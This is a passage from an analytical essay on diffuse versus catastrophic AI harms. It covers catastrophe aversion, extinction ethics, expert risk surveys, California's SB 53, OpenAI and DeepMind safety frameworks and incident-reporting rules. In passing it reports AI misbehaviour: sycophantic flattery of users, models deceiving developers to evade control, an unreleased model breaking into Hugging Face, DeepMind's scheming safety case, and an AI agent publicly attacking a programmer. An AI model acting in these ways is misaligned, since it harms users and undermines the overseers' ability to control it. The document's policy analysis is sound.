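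Even if such a process had begun, people might not recognise it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use, because safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. In the paper's example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, and a reviewer would approve it. But over many conversations, the assistant learns which explanations the user likes and keeps supplying them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

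Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms escape attention: there is no striking event, it is hard to tell whether the AI caused a change in someone or only coincided with it, and researchers must follow people over time instead of scoring single replies. They also suspect that chatbots could influence people through a tighter feedback loop than social media. A social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection, remember the objection the next week, and use what it has learned about the user's marriage in a conversation about work.

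The evidence from social media supports this only in part. Li and colleagues cite research showing that people whose moral outrage won approval online expressed more of it later. They also cite research linking social media use to better well-being in some adolescents and worse in others. Their evidence on AI comes partly from a three-week trial of sycophancy by Ibrahim and colleagues. They say their comparison identifies mechanisms to investigate and doesn't prove that repeated use of AI is harmful. Looking for such patterns also raises a privacy problem, because a company can't track how a user changes over time without keeping and analysing a record of private conversations.

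The main objection to all these accounts is that societies notice what is happening to them and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises it against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that people interpret new technology, organise and fight over it, whereas in these scenarios they look on passively while every feedback loop makes matters worse. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI during its strike in 2023. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely because he expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, would regulate AI more strictly than the United States.

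Jedlička is surely right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. Societies eventually responded effectively to both leaded petrol and CFCs. But the response to leaded petrol came about 50 years after the first deaths, and Jedlička's own examples show that resistance can fail. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also describes how early choices about a technology can become very expensive to reverse, as happened with the width of railway tracks, so a society may notice a problem and still be stuck with it.

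Kulveit and colleagues reply more specifically that noticing a harm won't help people who have lost the means to act. The writers' strike won limits on the use of AI because the studios couldn't make their programmes without writers. If studios no longer needed them, the same writers could be just as angry and well organised, but a strike would cost their employers nothing.

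## Whether a catastrophe counts for more than its victims added together

A harm that destroys people's means of recovery keeps doing damage after the first deaths. Many people may have only this further damage in mind when they call one disaster with 1,000 victims worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Others think the disaster is worse even if it causes no further harm, simply because so many people die together.

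### Further harm and extra weight

Suppose an explosion kills 1,000 of the 3,000 people in a small town, including most of its doctors, firefighters and teachers. Others die of injuries they would have survived if the hospital had been working, the school closes, and employers leave. If 1,000 people instead die in separate accidents across a large country, hospitals keep working, and nearly every bereaved family has neighbours who can help. The explosion is worse because it also harms many people beyond the 1,000 it kills at once. Anyone who adds up harms can count those people without giving any death extra weight. A failure in a shared AI model could have similar effects if the people in danger and their usual rescuers all relied on it.

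Rheinberger and Treich (2016) point out in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that the American President and Vice President avoid flying together to reduce the chance of losing both at once. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, the chance of losing both leaders is one in a million on a shared flight and one in a trillion on separate flights, but the expected number of deaths is the same.

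Grief can be a reason to concentrate a risk instead. Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one of them will certainly die and three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all surviving and a one-in-four chance of all dying, which would leave none of them to grieve. The expected number of deaths is again the same, but Schelling thought the family should fly together.

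Giving extra weight to the number of deaths is a separate matter. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected toll. Someone with this preference would rather have a billion people run independent risks, as in pattern B, than linked ones, as in pattern C, even if only the number of deaths mattered.

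### How safety regulators draw the line

Engineers who assess chemical plants and dams often use a frequency–number curve, or FN curve. For each number N, it shows the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and call a plant's risk intolerable if its curve rises above the limit anywhere.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives one point on such a limit. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that they may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums,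 so they don't directly provide a limit for AI.

To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, a regulator has to choose how steeply it falls. The usual formula is F(N) ≤ C/N^α, where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, a line with α = 1 is neutral, while one with α = 2 is averse to large accidents, because accidents with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. These are the two lines that pass through HSE's point:

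| Deaths in one accident | Neutral limit (α = 1) | Averse limit (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | once in 50,000 years | once in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | once in 500,000 years | once in 50 million years |

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Suppose one plant sits exactly on the neutral line for every toll from one to 1,000. Its expected toll is the sum of F(N) over all those values, or about 0.075 deaths a year. A second plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills 50 people and happens on average once in 4,000 years, so its expected toll is 0.0125 deaths a year. The second plant breaks the limit and the first does not, although the first causes six times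 as many deaths on average. Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the average harm from accidents.

In practice, HSE gives large accidents some extra attention but does not treat its limit as absolute. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on sites with major accident hazards, quotes guidance that inspectors should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when judging whether a safety measure costs too much. But under the *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, inspectors do not force a site to reduce a risk that is a concern only because many people could die at once.

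### The person who dies alone

Some analysts have proposed a similar formula for the harm itself, in which an accident that kills N people is as bad as N^α separate deaths. Even with α = 1.1, an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as nearly 2,000 separate deaths. A regulator who used this figure would choose to prevent that accident over saving 1,900 people who would otherwise die one at a time.

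The regulator would then have to tell the family of someone who died alone that her death counted for about half as much as it would have in a crowd. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) reports in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that many people find such a view irrational or even morally repugnant for this reason. The regulator has no obvious reply. A steeper formula might be a rough allowance for uncounted further harm, such as destroyed hospitals, but then the regulator needs evidence of how large that harm is.

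Linnerooth-Buyer thinks a different aversion is easier to defend. People may dislike having a whole group's fate depend on a single gamble, because each person then has less control over what happens to them. Chatbot users could reasonably make that complaint about an update nobody asked them to approve. But the complaint is about control, and it doesn't make any death count for more.

Disasters may also receive attention because they warn of future trouble. For this reason, Slovic and colleagues (1984) argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* against using any function of the number killed to measure an accident's impact. An accident that kills nobody can be alarming if it reveals that engineers don't understand a reactor, while a coach crash with 30 victims may reveal nothing new.

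Surveys give little support to catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic risk, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In one survey, 222 people compared a single accident on the London Underground that killed 25 to 30 people with separate accidents that killed the same number in total. 20 per cent agreed that the single accident was worse, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. People may see repeated accidents as a sign of negligence and a single large one as bad luck.

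The answers also depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome. Such unstable preferences are a poor basis for deciding how much a death should count.

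Fear of disasters can itself cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* estimates that this switch killed more people on the road over the next three months than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights.

### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another appealing aim, sharing risk equally. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, so exactly one person will die. Giving each of them an independent one-in-two risk seems fairer. The expected toll is still one, but now there is a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does.

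Let u(n) be the value of an outcome with n deaths. Someone who prefers the equal risks, and who cares about outcomes only through the number of deaths, must accept that

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1).

This simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1), so the person must prefer an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one death for certain. A catastrophe-averse person has the opposite preference, so nobody can consistently hold both.

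Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, tested which preference people have. Participants chose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one-in-100 risk of death for each person in the group. The second option carries a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 participants, 100 chose the certain death, but when Keller and Sarin later repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

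The conflict is also less general than it sounds. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits the relevance of his result to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, both face the same risk and they can't die together. If it decides whether both live or both die, their risks are still equal, but if one dies, both do. An AI developer could make its users less likely to be harmed together by giving different groups different models, without changing any one user's risk, though it would then have more models to test.

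### A war that leaves nobody

So far, a catastrophe has counted for more only when it does more harm to more people. Extinction may be a special case because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. The Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so after the first war almost all of human history could still lie ahead.

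Parfit was right about how most people compare catastrophes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of his comparison in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people. Most participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99 percent of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause 80 million more. If only those deaths count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the people who would never be born. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, and each lives for a century,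 there will be 10^16 future lives. Counting the loss of those lives makes the second step more than a million times as bad as the first. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

This argument assumes that the survivors of the first war would rebuild, that future lives would be good on the whole, and that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers reject the last assumption. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything and has no complaint. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses a theory like Scanlon's to argue that extinction would wrong the people it killed or traumatised, but not the people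 it prevented from existing.

Others give extinction special importance without adding up future lives. Frick (2017), in *On the Survival of Humanity*, argues that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives us a reason to preserve it but not to maximize its population. Samuel Scheffler argues that the end of humanity would also be a loss to the living, because much of what they do, from cancer research to writing novels, would lose its point for them if they knew that nobody would come after them.

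Neutrality about new people, the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, is hard to state consistently. John Broome compares a world without a certain child to two otherwise identical worlds, one where she has a good life and one where she has an excellent life. If neither is better or worse than the world without her, the two worlds with her seem to be equally good. But the one where her life is excellent is clearly better. A defender of neutrality can reply that worlds with and without her can't be compared, but that makes it difficult to say how much anyone should give up to protect future generations.

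Policy can depend on the answer. Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) modelled climate policies that change the risk of human extinction and found that the most ambitious policy did best under assumptions that included a preference for large populations.

### The break-even probability

To compare a catastrophe with a diffuse harm, we can ask how likely the catastrophe must be for the two to have the same expected toll. If a diffuse harm kills D people a year and a catastrophe would cost L lives, the break-even probability is D/L a year. For an illustrative diffuse toll of 1,000 deaths a year, which is equal in total to 21 minutes lost by each of a billion users, the results are:

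| Catastrophe | Lives lost | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kills a million people | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Kills everyone, counting only the living | 8,000,000,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Kills everyone, counting Bostrom's future lives as well | about 10^16 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The middle row doesn't depend on any assumption about unborn people. So if expected deaths are what matters, even someone who agrees with Narveson should think that an annual chance of extinction above one in eight million is worse than 1,000 deaths a year.

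Published estimates of the risk from AI are much higher than that. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, this is about a one in 2,600 chance each year, or three million expected deaths a year. The tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Even the lowest figure implies 80,000 expected deaths, or roughly 10,000 a year over the eight years from the tournament to 2030. Judged by expected value, catastrophe therefore seems to be the larger problem.

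The size of a risk doesn't settle what a developer should do next. If a cheap change would halve the diffuse toll, it would save 500 lives a year. To save as many of the world's 8 billion people on average, work on catastrophic risk would have to reduce the annual chance of extinction by one in 16 million, and a large risk may be very hard to reduce.

The probabilities also rest on little evidence. We would need about 24 million years without an extinction to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that the annual chance of extinction is below one in eight million. No other record would let us distinguish one in eight million from one in eight billion, yet the first would match the diffuse toll and the second would equal one expected death a year.

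Ignorance doesn't make a risk small, however. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that AI can't cause extinction but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the annual risk is one in 10,000. Her overall estimate of the annual risk is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. She would reach the break-even point even if she gave the pessimistic theory only a one in 800 chance of being right. But her 1 per cent is a guess, and a different guess could reverse the result. Delaying an AI system might also raise some other risk of extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against pandemics.

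Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses would dominate every choice. If Bostrom's future lives count in full, a company could justify leaving a fault that killed 1,000 users a year by saying that the engineers who could fix it had slightly more than a one-in-ten-trillion chance each year of preventing extinction by doing something else. Anyone could make such a claim without it being possible to check. Giving catastrophes a special weight can make the problem worse. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* shows that some rules for combining people's interests treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad, even though the loss to each person is limited.

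One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes such thresholds as widespread in American risk regulation, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses an individual risk of one in a million a year as a guideline for what is broadly acceptable. This does not help if the threshold applies to each person's risk. In a population of eight billion, a diffuse harm that kills about 1,000 people a year and a one-in-eight-million annual chance of extinction both give each person a one-in-eight-million annual risk of death, so the threshold would dismiss both. If the threshold applies instead to the probability of the whole event, it would count the diffuse deaths but dismiss the extinction risk. Eight companies could then each create a risk just below the threshold, and nobody would have to count the combined risk, which would be well above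 it.

Anyone who refuses to follow the arithmetic also faces a version of the spectrum argument. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas start with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly make it slightly less likely but vastly larger. Each change looks like an improvement, but enough of them lead to a gamble with almost no chance of success.

The objection to tiny probabilities is strong when the figure is a one-in-ten-trillion chance invented to support an argument. It is much weaker against a 0.01 per cent chance of 800 million deaths within eight years, because people routinely insure their homes against risks about that likely. Whether the catastrophe outweighs the diffuse harm then depends mainly on whether such estimates are roughly correct.

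### How experts rate the two kinds

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this first assuming that companies and governments would add no new protections.

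Of the five risks the experts rated most severe, false or misleading information is the closest to a diffuse harm. It covers AI systems that unintentionally give people false beliefs. Dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or attacking computer systems, are closer to concentrated catastrophe.

| | False information | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3.44 | 3.49 |
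| Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Mean severity if the harm is not catastrophic | 3.21 | 3.08 |

The last row can be calculated from the other two. For false information, catastrophic outcomes contribute 5 × 0.128 = 0.64 to the mean. The other 87.2 per cent of outcomes contribute the remaining 2.80, so their average is 3.21. False information and dangerous capabilities have nearly the same mean because the experts expected false information to do slightly more harm if no catastrophe occurred, but gave dangerous capabilities a considerably higher chance of catastrophe.

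They cancel only because every step on the scale counts equally. On the scale for physical harm, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 means up to a million deaths, and level 5 means more than a million. Suppose typical tolls at these levels were 10, 10,000 and 10 million. The expected toll would then be about 1.3 million for false information and 2.2 million for dangerous capabilities, with almost all of both coming from the catastrophic outcomes. The two differ by about 1 per cent in mean severity but would differ by nearly 70 per cent in expected deaths.

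The real gap could be larger or smaller. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the groups that rated the two risks were partly different, since 71 of the experts claimed expertise in false information and 120 in dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and report that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than other experts.

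All 272 experts were also asked which three risks worried them most. Overreliance and unsafe use, a category that includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture.

"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. An expert could choose that level for a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a worldwide loss of the ability to tell fact from fiction. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency values a life at about $8 million. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to about $8 trillion, 80 times the financial threshold. The level has no upper limit, so a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm could include a substantial chance of extinction or almost none.

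## How laws, company rules and incident reports treat the two kinds of harm

Legislators have to define a catastrophe more precisely than an expert answering a survey does, because companies need to know when they must file a report. Legislators have to choose how many deaths count, over what period and from what causes, and those choices determine which failures get recorded. Several rules written since 2025 cover a large number of deaths in one event but not the same number scattered over a year.

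### Fifty deaths in a single incident

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. It applies to models that developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in "a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

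- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The threshold of 50 applies to incidents involving harm from a catastrophic risk, but not to the other kinds. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a single resulting death or injury makes the incident reportable. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the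 incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Under SB 53, a developer may have to report a single death if a model escapes, but the law has no category for deaths that follow from ordinary use, however many there are.

### 150 deaths, one conversation at a time

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 150 deaths in a year by encouraging suicidal users and giving dangerous medical advice, and each death follows a separate conversation.

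The developer would probably not have to report any of these deaths under SB 53. Each conversation looks like a separate incident with one death. Since the law doesn't define "single incident", a lawyer could argue that the incident was the faulty update behind all 150 conversations, which would bring the toll above 50. But the chatbot still wouldn't have done any of the three things the law lists. Encouraging a suicide is a separate crime from murder in California, and it isn't on the list. So deleting "a single incident" from the law would not be enough to cover these deaths.

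In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had not been negligent. Its definition of catastrophic harm would cover the 150 deaths, because it includes 100 or more deaths from either a single event or the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months.

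| Failure | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Catastrophic under the model bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, and one attack kills 60 people | Yes | Not on the number of deaths |
| A chatbot contributes to 150 deaths in a year, each after a separate conversation | No | Yes, if it caused them |
| A billion users each lose 21 minutes | No | No |

The model bill resembles limited aggregation in that it adds up deaths, as in pattern B, but not lost minutes, as in pattern A. Its test for property is closer to full aggregation, because it counts total damage of more than $1 billion over 12 months. If a court treated money lost through bad advice as damage to property, a loss of slightly over a dollar for each of a billion users would count as a catastrophe.

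Any threshold produces odd results near its edge. A developer whose models killed 99 people every year for a decade would never reach the bill's limit, even though the total would be 990 deaths. Three developers whose models each killed 60 people in the same year would also stay below it, because the bill does not add deaths across companies.

Proof would be a bigger obstacle. Under the bill, families wouldn't have to show that a developer was careless, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. Under the bill's definition, a family suing over one of many scattered deaths would also need evidence of at least 99 others. OpenAI disputes causation even in the Adam Raine case, where the court has a long record of his conversations. A family that couldn't meet the bill's requirements could still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, which the bill leaves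 in place.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI has its own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or even to go on developing. The version of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an ability of its models only if the risk it creates meets five tests:

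- **Plausible**: there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable**: OpenAI can test models for the ability.
- **Severe**: the harm could reach the size in the definition.
- **Net new**: nobody could do the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

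Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI are the three areas that meet OpenAI's criteria. If a model reaches a "High" level of ability in one of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company dropped its "low" and "medium" levels.

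Unlike SB 53, the framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so 5,000 deaths after 5,000 separate conversations would be severe. They might still fail the other tests. People could already get bad advice in 2021, although not from one source used by a billion people. The last test is harder to apply because it doesn't specify who must be able to recover. The harm is irremediable if the victims must recover, but not if it is enough for OpenAI to withdraw the model and prevent further deaths. A slow harm that doctors can't reverse, like lead poisoning, would pass, but one that people could recover from would not.

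OpenAI published this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The framework applies to an update only if the model could plausibly cross a new threshold of ability. Flattery doesn't make a model better at designing weapons or attacking computers, so OpenAI had no reason under the framework to stop that release.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

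The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, mostly dating from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, explaining that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

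Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Fortune reported that safety experts were divided about the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with further training), not that it had changed how it treated persuasion.

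A more direct objection is that OpenAI's first reason for removing persuasion is partly circular, because persuasion didn't fit a definition that OpenAI had written itself. A definition based on thousands of deaths or a huge economic loss will nearly always exclude a change in what people believe, even if the change affects an election. Persuasion can also be measured, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded human experts. But most of the effect in their experiment had disappeared within a year, which partly supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is unlike a biological weapon. The removal is easier to defend as a decision about where pre-release tests are useful than as a judgement that manipulation does little harm.

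### The return of manipulation in 2026

OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It wrote this second framework to show how it meets its legal obligations, mainly SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore works with two definitions of grave harm. The Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, while the newer framework's includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident.

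The new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU code names the same four areas, which probably explains why manipulation came back. OpenAI sets out levels of ability for the first three areas and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It has no levels yet for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

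That argument has some force. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the sycophancy of April 2025, and users found it within days. But monitoring restrains a company only if some result would oblige it to act, and the framework doesn't give a rate of manipulation at which OpenAI would have to withdraw or change a model. The category is also narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which don't include a chatbot that flatters a lonely user because people rewarded flattery during training.

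Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework because a new model, Astra, appeared to be near the critical level in cybersecurity and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was still using the older framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level.

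Both events were the kind of sudden danger for which OpenAI had designed the framework, and its response is also aimed at sudden danger. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. An alert that fast may be soon enough to stop a break-in, but to notice that users are slowly losing touch with their friends, a company would have to compare measurements taken months apart.

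### Harm that happens regularly

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) excludes diffuse harm more openly. It defines severe harm as harm from an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold to society, but adds that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". It gives the example of a fatal self-driving car crash, which doesn't count because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

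The definition is meant to help developers choose a method for addressing a harm. Shah and colleagues think developers can observe most harms and then fix what went wrong, but that severe harms call for precautions, because observing them first would mean letting them happen. Harms that happen regularly can be observed many times, so the distinction makes sense for this purpose.

Regularity is a poor guide to how much harm there is. Road crashes kill over a million people a year worldwide, and they are regular partly because there are so many of them. The definition compares one crash, rather than the total from all crashes, with humanity as a whole. In pattern B, a billion users each run a one-in-a-million risk, so about a thousand people predictably die every time.

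Outside reviewers had a practical problem with the same definition when they assessed DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until the developer says how much harm counts as severe. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not explained why it gave no assurance about lesser harms. They then adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They took it from a New York law and British government guidance, both of which count harm from a single incident.

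Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, has no threshold of this kind for ordinary requests. Under it, Claude should weigh how severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude would then consider small risks spread across many users when choosing a single reply. But this is guidance for Claude's judgement, and it doesn't tell Anthropic to count the harms that still occur.

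### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the cases they are meant to catch. They first designed a procedure of their own, drawing on rules from public health, finance, aviation and other fields. It has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
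2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Is it so dangerous that authorities should know at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt? Help with a weapon of mass destruction is one example.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
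6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The assessor reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should have information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change.

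| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
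| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

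The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. At the peak, people were making about 6,700 of the images an hour, but each might rate only 2 or 3 on the scale. Likewise, nobody can say that a user would have stayed well without a particular chatbot reply. Both cases led to escalation only because the fourth criterion let the assessors judge many small incidents together. SB 53 has no such step. Gomez and colleagues found no working version of it in the EU's AI Act either, although the Act mentions risks that spread at scale.

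The result for these two cases is less certain than it appears in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the procedure has no rule for combining distress, dependence and loss of dignity. The assessors used their own judgment to rate the combined harm as severe, and another team might have disagreed. The assessors had also designed the procedure and chosen the incidents, and Gomez and colleagues recommend further tests with other people.

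### How European law groups incidents

The EU already requires banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause, under rules that accompany its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). This prevents a firm from avoiding a report by treating one faulty system as many small incidents. The thresholds for a major incident include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

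The AI Act has a much lower threshold than SB 53 but no similar rule for grouping harms. A "serious incident" can be one death or serious harm to one person's health. The definition also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues think parts of this are too vague for a company to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether a user's health has suffered "serious harm", let alone whether a reply has infringed a fundamental right.

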